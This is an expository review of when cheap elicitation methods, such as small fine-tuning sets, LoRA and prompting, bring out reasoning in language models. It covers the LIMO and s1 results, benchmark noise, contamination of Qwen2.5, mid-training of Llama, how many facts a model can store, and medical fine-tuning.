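# When cheap methods for drawing out reasoning fail: the roles of model size and pre-training knowledge

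## What cheap elicitation is and how a threshold is measured

Large language models are trained in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over terabytes of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. Developers then add post-training, which usually begins with instruction tuning, where the model trains on requests paired with good responses. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, which makes the better of the model's own outputs more probable. A name ending in "Instruct" or "Chat" normally means the model has had post-training.

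Elicitation is the attempt to bring out an ability that a model already has but does not show, rather than teach it a new one. A study's starting model is the one it begins from, either base or instruction-tuned. Elicitation counts as cheap when it takes no more than a prompt, a small intervention while the model runs, about a thousand training examples, or a very small change to the weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) groups such methods into those that need little data, those that change few parameters, and those that act only at run time and leave the weights unchanged. LoRA is in the second group because it trains add-on matrices that amount to less than 1% of the model. The third group includes prompting and steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations.

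### Training methods and reasoning traces

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers by raising the probability of each token in them. SFT is called distillation when a stronger model, the teacher, writes the answers for the model being trained, the student. In the usual method, as described in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026), the teacher writes a worked solution to each training problem. The researchers keep the solutions whose final answer matches the known one, and the student trains on those.

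Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no worked solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely. The method therefore provides little training signal on problems that the model never solves.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. A short chain goes fairly directly to the result, while a long one can run to thousands of tokens and includes checking, backtracking and second attempts. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), distilling the long traces of strong reasoning models has become the main way to pass reasoning on to small student models.

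### The benchmarks and their noise

Four test sets recur in this literature. They differ in difficulty and also, less obviously, in how finely they can measure anything.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Worth of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 0.08 points |
| MATH-500 | Competition problems of mixed difficulty, selected by OpenAI from the larger MATH set | 500 | 0.2 points |
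| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics | 198 | 0.5 points |
| AIME 2024 | A hard US high-school competition; every answer is an integer from 000 to 999 | 30 | 3.3 points |

Models that do well on easy math problems can still fail on hard ones. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several other models with competitive GSM8K scores solve no AIME problems.

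The standard score, pass@1, is the chance that one sampled answer is right, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. EngGPT2-16B-A3B scores 40.0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 73.3% with eight. If it had a 40% chance on every problem, eight attempts would have solved about 98% of them. Its success rate must therefore vary widely across problems, and it failed eight of the thirty on every attempt. Researchers use pass@k to estimate coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model already gives to correct solutions. Guessing has little effect on this estimate on AIME, where a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. On GPQA, which has four options per question, eight random guesses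 would include the right answer 90% of the time.

An AIME test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth about 3.3 points. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports AIME scores of 0.0, 3.3 and 10.0 for one small student under different training sets, which correspond to zero, one and three problems solved. Scores also vary with random sampling. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reran nine models with 20 random seeds each and reports standard deviations in pass@1 of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the smallest test sets. (Independent sampling on 30 problems can produce a true standard deviation of at most about 9 points, so the upper figure may describe a range.) On AIME 2025, which also has 30 problems, the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports scores from 30% to 70% for one distilled 70-billion-parameter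 model, depending on the run. Averaging over four samples per problem halves the sampling error. A gain of forty points is easy to distinguish from this noise, but a gain of three is not.

### From LIMA to reasoning

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea that a thousand examples might be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a true base model, on 1,000 prompts and responses (roughly 750,000 tokens), with no reinforcement learning. Human judges compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems, and rated them as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

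They explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training, and that later training "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should suffice, because form is quick to learn. But the evidence was preferences between chat responses, which depend heavily on form. According to a footnote, a 7-billion-parameter version trained more stably with at least 2,000 examples, an early hint that the number of examples needed might depend on the model.

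Mathematics is a harder case for the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a handful of examples fixes a model's style, while its scores on mathematics and multi-step questions keep rising with more data. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated what a model can gain from restyling its tokens alone and found that this accounts for much of safety training but falls short on reasoning. A more recent version of the hypothesis holds that SFT teaches form, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers improves the reasoning itself. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) interprets its results this way, which come from a single base model of one billion parameters.

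Part of the dispute arose because words like "knowledge" were used loosely, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a definition to settle it. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity of the task given the model, written C(T_δ | θ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches score δ with access to those weights. The program must contain, in compressed form, whatever the adaptation requires, whether that is the prompt, the training examples or the changed parameters. The model is adaptable to the task within a budget b if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that a small b is enough for many hard tasks, given a pre-trained model. No one can compute the shortest program, so every measured length is an upper bound.

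The measurements support a qualified version of the claim. Untreated base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program that small cannot hold much mathematics. Some of the gain probably comes from getting the model to answer in the expected form, which is also elicitation, but a less interesting kind. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. The objection from Raghavendra and colleagues therefore still holds for high targets, because a few examples can produce a large gain and still fall short of what training could achieve.

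In 2025 two groups applied the approach to long chains of thought. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 800 selected traces and raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.5 to 63.3. They linked an "elicitation threshold" to the model's pre-trained knowledge and the quality of the demonstrations. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained the same model on 1,000 traces and raised its score from 26.7 to 50.0, or 56.7 with a method that extends the model's reasoning when it would otherwise end. Their grader marked only 53.6% of the training traces as reaching a correct answer. The gain seems more likely to come from the model picking up a way of working than from learning new mathematical facts from the examples.

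The two papers report scores ten points apart for the same untreated model. Ye and colleagues averaged four random samples per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues took the single most probable continuation, and other details of the test set-up may differ too. The gain is large against either baseline, but whether a smaller gain showed up at all could depend on which baseline was used.

Both papers also call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct their "base model", meaning only the model they started from. This usage is common, but an instruction-tuned model has already had a great deal of post-training, and whatever 800 examples bring out of it may have entered during that stage. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits of adaptation to reach its best GSM8K score, while for the post-trained version anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference.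 The post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, success with so few examples on an Instruct model is weak evidence about what pre-training alone supplies.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Studies use different tests to decide which models respond to cheap elicitation, often without noting the difference. One test, used in the (b, δ) definition above, is whether the treated model reaches some high score. Under this test, a model that already scores δ untreated passes even with an empty program.

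Another test is whether one treatment beats another on the same model. Li and colleagues measure this with the "learnability gap", the score after training on long traces minus the score after training on short ones. This is the right comparison for someone who has decided to fine-tune and must choose the data, but it doesn't include the untreated model's score.

The remaining test compares the treated model's score with its score before treatment. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran Li and colleagues' experiments with this comparison added. Distillation had lowered the student's mathematics scores in most configurations, so ranking the treatments in those cases only shows which ones lowered the scores least.

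An invented example shows how much the tests' results can differ. Models A to D are ordered from smallest to largest, the treatment of interest is training on long traces, and a score of 60 or more counts as high.

| Model | Before treatment | After short traces | After long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| B | 30 | 41 | 35 |
| C | 52 | 45 | 49 |
| D | 66 | 60 | 63 |

The threshold is at model D under the high-score test, because D is the only model to reach 60 with long traces. It is at C if long traces are compared with short ones, because C is the smallest model that does better with long traces. It is at B if long traces are compared with no treatment, because B rises from 30 to 35, although it would score higher with short traces. D has the highest score of any model with long traces, but it scored higher still without treatment.

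Real students show the same pattern. On Object Counting, a task where the model adds up items in a list, Kajitsuka and colleagues report a score of 82.0 for an untreated 7-billion-parameter student, 53.0 after training on short traces and 40.0 after training on long ones. These are single runs on about a hundred questions, but noise is unlikely to explain losses that large. Comparing only the last two scores would correctly show that this student learns better from short traces than from long ones, but would miss that both made it worse.

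Only a comparison with the untreated model tests elicitation. If the treated model does no better than before, the treatment has brought nothing out. The gain threshold is the weakest starting model whose score a given method improves. It is specific to the method and the benchmark, and stronger models do not necessarily gain too, as C and D illustrate. A fair comparison uses the same prompt, sampling and length limit before and after treatment, since a tight limit can cut off a long trace before it reaches an answer. A gain alone does not prove elicitation, because training can also teach. The argument that the ability was already there rests on how little the treatment contained.

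### Candidate causes

Several things might decide where the gain threshold falls. The model may need enough relevant knowledge from pre-training for the demonstrations to draw on. Parameter count may matter in its own right, if a small network cannot carry out the reasoning it is shown. The demonstrations may be too long for the student. The intervention may be too weak, or so strong that it disrupts abilities the model already had. Coverage may also matter, because a method that makes good attempts more likely may need a model that already makes some.

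These causes are hard to separate because, within a model family, larger models usually know more, handle long traces better and solve more problems without elicitation. Comparing small and large models therefore doesn't show which of these differences is responsible for the result. A cleaner experiment changes one of them at a time, for instance by giving the same examples to two models of equal size but different pre-training, or by giving one model traces of different lengths for the same problems.

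## Pre-training knowledge at a fixed model size

Ye and colleagues built LIMO to test their Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, that a few examples are enough to draw out reasoning under two conditions. The model's weights must already contain the knowledge that the problems require, and the examples must show, step by step, how to use it. They argue that the number of examples needed then does not depend on the task's difficulty, so competition mathematics could take as few as chat does. They think recent models meet the first condition because training data has grown so much. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens of all kinds and, by Ye and colleagues' count, used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone in Llama 3.

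### Choosing the 800 examples

Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems from sources such as past AIME papers, the MATH set and NuminaMath, a large public collection of competition problems. They discarded every problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could solve within a few attempts. They then ran stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it, several times on the rest and kept only the problems these models seldom solved. In the first version of the paper, this left 817 problems, and the trained model scored 57.1 on AIME. For the revised version, they ranked a pool of 2,125 questions by a rule-based quality score for each question's best reasoning trace. Training on the top 800 gave the score of 63.3.

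The second condition is easier to test than the first, because the starting model can stay the same. For 500 of the questions, several correct solutions by different models were sorted into five quality levels using the paper's scoring rules. Training on each higher level gave better results on both AIME 2024 and MATH-500. Correctness can't explain the difference, since every solution was correct, but the levels may also have differed in solution length and in which models wrote the solutions.

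The choice of problems also mattered. The LIMO paper compared three sets of 500 problems of rising difficulty, all solved by DeepSeek-R1. Changing only the problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5 with the hardest set, which consisted of AIME problems. Some of this gain may come from practice on the same kind of question, but the resulting model also scored 91.2 on MATH-500 without training on any MATH problems. Training on 100,000 lower-quality NuminaMath solutions lowered the average score across all the paper's benchmarks from 49.9 to 32.3, while training on LIMO's 800 examples raised it to 78.1.

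### The same examples in two 32-billion-parameter models

Testing the first condition requires two models that differ in little besides knowledge. Ye and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family with the same architecture, and trained both on the LIMO examples. They say Qwen2.5 had better pre-training data, particularly in mathematics and code.

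| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, untreated | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, after LIMO | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, untreated | not given | not given |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, after LIMO | 9.2 | 65.2 |

(The 65.2 follows from the reported gap of 30.4 points.)

The comparison shows the two models' final scores but not how much each one gained, because there are no untreated scores for Qwen1.5. This matters little on AIME, where Qwen1.5 would have gained only 9.2 points even if it had solved nothing beforehand, while Qwen2.5 gained 46.8.

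On MATH-500, Qwen2.5 gained 16.2 points. Qwen1.5 gained more than that if its untreated score was below 49.0, which is quite possible for a model of its generation. The examples may therefore have helped Qwen1.5, the older model, more than Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, the easier test. If so, Qwen1.5 was above the gain threshold for MATH-500 and possibly below it for AIME, and Qwen2.5's extra knowledge gave it access to harder problems.

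The two models also differ in more than pre-training. They went through different post-training, and the demonstrations probably suited the newer model better. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B wrote the demonstrations, and the last two descend from Qwen2.5. A model probably already assigns higher probability to traces from its close relatives, so it has to change less to imitate them. Qwen2.5 did not need such traces, however, since 500 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 alone were enough for the score of 51.5. It is unknown whether Qwen1.5 would have done better with traces from an unrelated teacher.

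Pre-training knowledge can include facts (such as the statement of a theorem), procedures (such as how to solve a congruence or count cases without overlap), and familiarity with the format of long reasoning. A model may lack any one of these even if it has the others, and richer pre-training data could supply what is missing. The data could also contain the test problems themselves, which would raise scores without making the model better at mathematics.

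### Had Qwen2.5 seen the test problems?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, investigated why reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, even though such rewards carry no information about the right answer. The same training did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse. They suspected that benchmark problems had leaked into Qwen's pre-training data (contamination). To check, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often its most probable continuation reproduced the rest exactly.

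| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Completion rates drop to zero on the two benchmarks that came out after Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after reading only 60% of the text, while Llama answered 2.4%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that the later Qwen3 models similarly score high on MATH-500 and AMC but very low on AIME 2025.

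Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the training algorithm's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. With the usual setting, the upper limit is 1.2 times the old value. For a token with probability 0.85, that limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so it never stops the token from rising. A token at 0.5 has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. On average, random rewards therefore raise the probability of tokens that were already very likely, and memorized answers consist of such tokens. If this is right, training on rewards that carry no information can bring out memorized answers, and training on 800 worked solutions could do the same.

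Wu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter mathematics version of Qwen2.5 completed the text of six of the thirty AIME 2024 problems, and the general version completed four. Recovering six remembered answers would add at most 20 points, less than half of LIMO's gain of 46.8 on that test. This estimate is rough because LIMO used a 32-billion-parameter model, which may remember more, and because a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question. On MATH-500, LIMO gained only 16.2 points, and memory could account for the whole gain.

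The completion test can give false alarms. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran it on seven models, with problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 as controls. Some of the models may have seen the 2025 problems, but AIME 2026 came out after all of them. When the models received 80% of the text, they completed 8.6% of the controls exactly, because many AIME problems end in a short request for a sum and little else remained to predict. With 40% or 60% of the text, there were no false alarms by exact match, so this problem does not affect the figures in the table above.

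Anand then looked for problems that one model completed closely and models from other families did not. This filter removed most of the apparent memorization, but 11.4% of MATH-500 remained for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. The test can also miss contamination. Two distilled models built on Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no recall on it, although Wu and colleagues found heavy recall in the 7-billion-parameter base model behind one of them. Further training may remove a model's ability to reproduce a problem without removing the advantage gained from training on it.

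Qwen is probably not the only contaminated model family. Using a different measure, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH of 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, against 14.8% for the reference model, Pythia-1.4B. The Llama score is hard to reconcile with the near-zero completion rates for Llama in Wu and colleagues' results. But if Llama models had seen MATH too, exposure to the benchmark can't fully explain why Qwen responds to treatments that fail on Llama.

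Newer problems are a better check, because memorizing old test items helps little with them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) deliberately mixed MATH test problems into the pre-training data of small models (34 to 344 million parameters). The resulting gains disappeared when the problems were reworded or their numbers were changed. Qwen2.5, however, does improve on problems it can't have seen. In *Seirênes* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2026 from 5.3 to 17.8. Before that training, the model scored only 10.2 on AIME 2024, which suggests that it was not reproducing whole memorized solutions to that test either.

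Wu and colleagues also generated clean problems, random arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, and trained models on sets of 5-step and 10-step problems. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own untrained best of 16 even with correct rewards. Wu and colleagues concede that this suggests Qwen2.5 is better at mathematics, but deny that this ability explains the gains from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly distinguishes being good at a task from having seen its test set, and gives examples of tasks where models did well and the completion test found no leakage.

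Contamination therefore makes LIMO's MATH-500 scores hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference on AIME. Repeating the Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 comparison on problems from 2025 or later, with scores for both models before fine-tuning, would give a much better estimate.

### A mathematics specialist at 1.5 billion parameters

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison between two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its mathematics version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. They trained both on solutions to 7,500 MATH problems, well above the thousand or so used in cheap methods. The general model averaged 34.2 over five benchmarks after training on short traces and 27.0 after training on long ones. The disadvantage of long traces was much smaller for the mathematics model, which also benefited more from a large teacher's solutions. Li and colleagues conjecture that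 small models have trouble learning from strong teachers largely because they have too little knowledge of the subject.

The two models are the same size and from the same family, so the comparison usefully complements LIMO. But a smaller learnability gap doesn't show that long traces raised the mathematics model's score above its original level. The Qwen2.5-Math line also had the highest completion rates in Wu and colleagues' tests, and MATH is one of the five benchmarks here.

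Li and colleagues also found that small base models had a larger gap than the corresponding Instruct models. Instruction tuning therefore changes how well a model learns from long traces, even when its pre-training is the same. This makes the different post-training of Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a more serious problem for LIMO's conclusion. Li and colleagues also found that the tokens that shifted most after training on long traces were mainly stylistic words, such as "wait" and "but". The training had mostly changed how the models wrote, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

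### Controlling pre-training directly

Developers of commercial models seldom reveal what their pre-training data contain, so comparisons between finished models involve a lot of guesswork. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained their own models. Each had 100 million parameters and a design like Qwen2.5's, and was trained on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. A generator creates a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the story can change while the arithmetic stays the same. An answer counted as correct only if the intermediate steps were also right.

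In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on problems of 2 to 20 operations in one kind of story, context A, but only on 2-operation problems in another, context B. They varied the share of pre-training data that came from context B, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half from each context, with up to 20 operations. The models did not learn to solve context B problems when that share was 0% or 0.1%. At 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

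This evidence is much cleaner than LIMO's because the models had the same size and the same later training. Context A had also exposed all of them to the arithmetic procedures. The models that failed lacked the connection between those procedures and the terms of context B, and a small amount of very easy material was enough to supply it.

The 1% figure shouldn't be applied to LIMO, though. Supervised fine-tuning provides worked solutions, so it might succeed with less exposure than reinforcement learning needs. The threshold could be anywhere between 0.1% and 1%. If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% of this pre-training is 100 million tokens, far more text than 800 reasoning traces contain.

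### Turning Llama into a model that responds like Qwen

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training. The model usually still learns to predict the next token, but on a narrower selection of better or more specialized text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on small models, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning outperformed reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, with the same total compute.

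In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used mid-training to find out what Llama lacks. They first applied the same reinforcement learning to the base models Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose substantially. Llama typically began its answers with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

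They then mid-trained the Llama model on various mixtures of 20 billion tokens and repeated the reinforcement learning each time. This allowed them to add ingredients separately:

- **Mathematical web pages.** A carefully filtered collection called MegaMath-Web-Pro led to much larger gains from reinforcement learning. Another collection, FineMath-4plus, helped only slightly, and the model still fell into repetition.
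- **Worked solutions.** With one part in ten of short solutions, Llama did no better than with web pages alone. The same share of long reasoning traces brought a significant further gain, but training became unstable, with sudden drops in score and runaway answer lengths.
- **Instruction data.** Adding 1% of ordinary requests and responses made the short solutions useful after about 200 training steps. With long traces it helped for a while but did not prevent the later decline. A different prompt and a gradually rising length limit made training more stable.

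For the final models, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. This alone raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 30.5 to 56.0 on GSM8K and from 7.4 to 22.4 on MATH-500. They then continued training with 20 billion tokens in three versions, one with short solutions, one with long traces and one with both. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version with long traces performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

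Llama's parameter count had not changed, so its size had not been the limit at this scale. However, the mid-training required considerable resources, and some of the added solutions came from data derived from GSM8K and MATH, so part of the improvement may reflect practice on problems similar to those in the tests. The experiment also used reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether 800 demonstrations would work equally well on the mid-trained Llama.

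Comparing the three versions also gives some indication of what familiarity with long reasoning adds. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on long traces had the lowest average on the four main benchmarks, at 23.5, compared with 25.5 for short solutions and 27.3 for the mixture. Afterwards, it scored slightly higher than both. At one billion parameters, the version with long traces stayed slightly behind. The effect may not come from format alone, since long traces also contain mathematics and demonstrate procedures. Wang and colleagues leave separating format from content to future work. Related experiments are also limited. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which adding artificial traces of reasoning behaviour during mid-training improved results after reinforcement learning, but only with small datasets and narrow tasks.

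Newer models may be trained on very large amounts of long reasoning before any post-training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training on 1.15 trillion tokens, about two thirds of which were reasoning data. Around half of that reasoning data was made by sampling several solutions to each hard problem from other open models. A few hundred demonstrations can hardly teach such a model the format of long reasoning, though they may prompt it to use that format more often. If they succeeded, that would be weak evidence of how well the same demonstrations would work on a model trained on the same mathematics only through textbooks and web pages.

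## Fields where the model lacks the facts

The comparison of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 used competition mathematics, which requires a modest number of theorems and a lot of skill in combining them. Medicine requires far more facts, and a solver cannot derive most of them. For example, a solver cannot work out which larger vessel an artery branches from by reasoning alone. If a model has not stored such a fact, a demonstration can help only by stating it or other facts that imply it.

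### How many facts fit in a few hundred traces

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a language model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models from scratch on short biographies. Since the attributes were random, a model could get them right only by storing them. The number of options for each attribute determines how much information a biography contains, about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

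The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A model of that size probably has room for the standard facts of medicine. If it lacks one, the more likely reason is that the fact appeared too rarely in training, or among too much irrelevant text. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the models stored one-twentieth as much from 100 exposures. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored slightly less than they had from 100 exposures without junk.

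A set of reasoning traces is tiny compared with the pre-training data. According to *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the 1,000 traces that Muennighoff and colleagues used run from about 2,500 to over 15,000 tokens, most often between 5,000 and 10,000. At 8,000 tokens each, 800 traces come to 6.4 million tokens. The 3.7 trillion mathematical tokens that Ye and colleagues counted for Llama 3 are about 580,000 times as many. If the traces were as dense in facts as the invented biographies, which hold 47 bits in some 70 tokens, they would contain about 4 million bits, or 0.03% of what a 7-billion-parameter model can store. Real traces contain much less, because most of the text is calculation, checking and repetition.

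The number of exposures is a tighter limit. Huang and colleagues made five passes over their thousand examples, so a fact that appears in one example gets five exposures and would have to appear in twenty to get a hundred. These figures don't transfer exactly, since Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch on very many facts, and a pre-trained model may need fewer repetitions to learn a single new one. But even if every example taught several facts, the total would be a few thousand, very few for a field like medicine.

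### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when fine-tuning examples contain facts the model doesn't know. They used Google's base model PaLM 2-S and short questions, such as who founded an organization or where a place is. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten prompts, and took the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

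The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to its accuracy.

After 50 passes, the model had learned all its training examples, and the unknown ones had done real damage. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions at its peak and 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that PaLM 2-S had originally answered correctly every time, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to all their runs:

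accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

Earlier work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests one possible mechanism. In that work, learning a new fact made its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Training worked best on facts that the model's most probable answer got right with some prompts but not with others. Training on these facts raised accuracy to 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts the model always got right. The gain seems to have come from practice in retrieving facts that the model had recalled unreliably, which is elicitation in the strict sense.

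These examples had one-line answers, and a long reasoning trace that connects a new fact to familiar ones might teach the fact better. But the five passes in Huang and colleagues' training fall in the early, harmless stage. If demonstrations rely on facts the student doesn't have, it will most likely learn the form of the reasoning and little of its content.

### Stored facts that the model can't reach

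A model may have stored a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable answers were correct on either task. It counted as known if the model met the same threshold on four separate questions without the passage. Two of these questions were reversed, for example asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

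GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning helps because the extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever their content, and because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

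The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. This exaggeration doesn't account for the benefit of reasoning, though, because the four questions are the same with and without it. A treatment that only makes a model reason for longer could therefore raise its score in a fact-heavy field. It would help less in a small model that hasn't stored the facts. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models mainly store more facts and don't necessarily recall them better.

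### Medicine

Huang and colleagues tried the thousand-trace method on medical questions. They collected 196,000 questions, mostly from exams, and removed those that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to the rest, and about 23,000 had correct answers and passed the final checks for duplicates and overlap with the tests. The researchers then trained both Qwen models on 1,000 of these, chosen to cover many areas of medicine, and also trained the smaller model on the full set.

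| Accuracy (%) | 7B, untreated | 7B, 1,000 traces | 7B, 23,000 traces | 32B, untreated | 32B, 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 64.5 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 83.5 |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 13.2 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 25.5 |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 72.6 | 77.5 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 77.6 |
| Average of all ten scores | 53.4 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 68.2 |

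(The untreated models had a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.)

Both models improved, so both were above the gain threshold, and elicitation with only a thousand traces can work in medicine. But the larger model gained more, especially on MedXpertQA. The two models scored almost the same on that test before elicitation, and the same traces then added 11 points to the larger model's score and 3 to the smaller one's. Small differences elsewhere in the table mean little, since Huang and colleagues, in a separate comparison, report an average of 56.6 for what appears to be the same 7-billion-parameter recipe that scores 57.8 here.

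Longer reasoning raised the scores up to about 4,000 tokens, then they levelled off or fell. Forcing the model to keep reasoning, a method from Muennighoff and colleagues that had helped on AIME, made little difference here. In one case a model correctly named the artery that blocks a fused kidney from rising to its normal position, then switched to a wrong answer when it was forced to keep reasoning.

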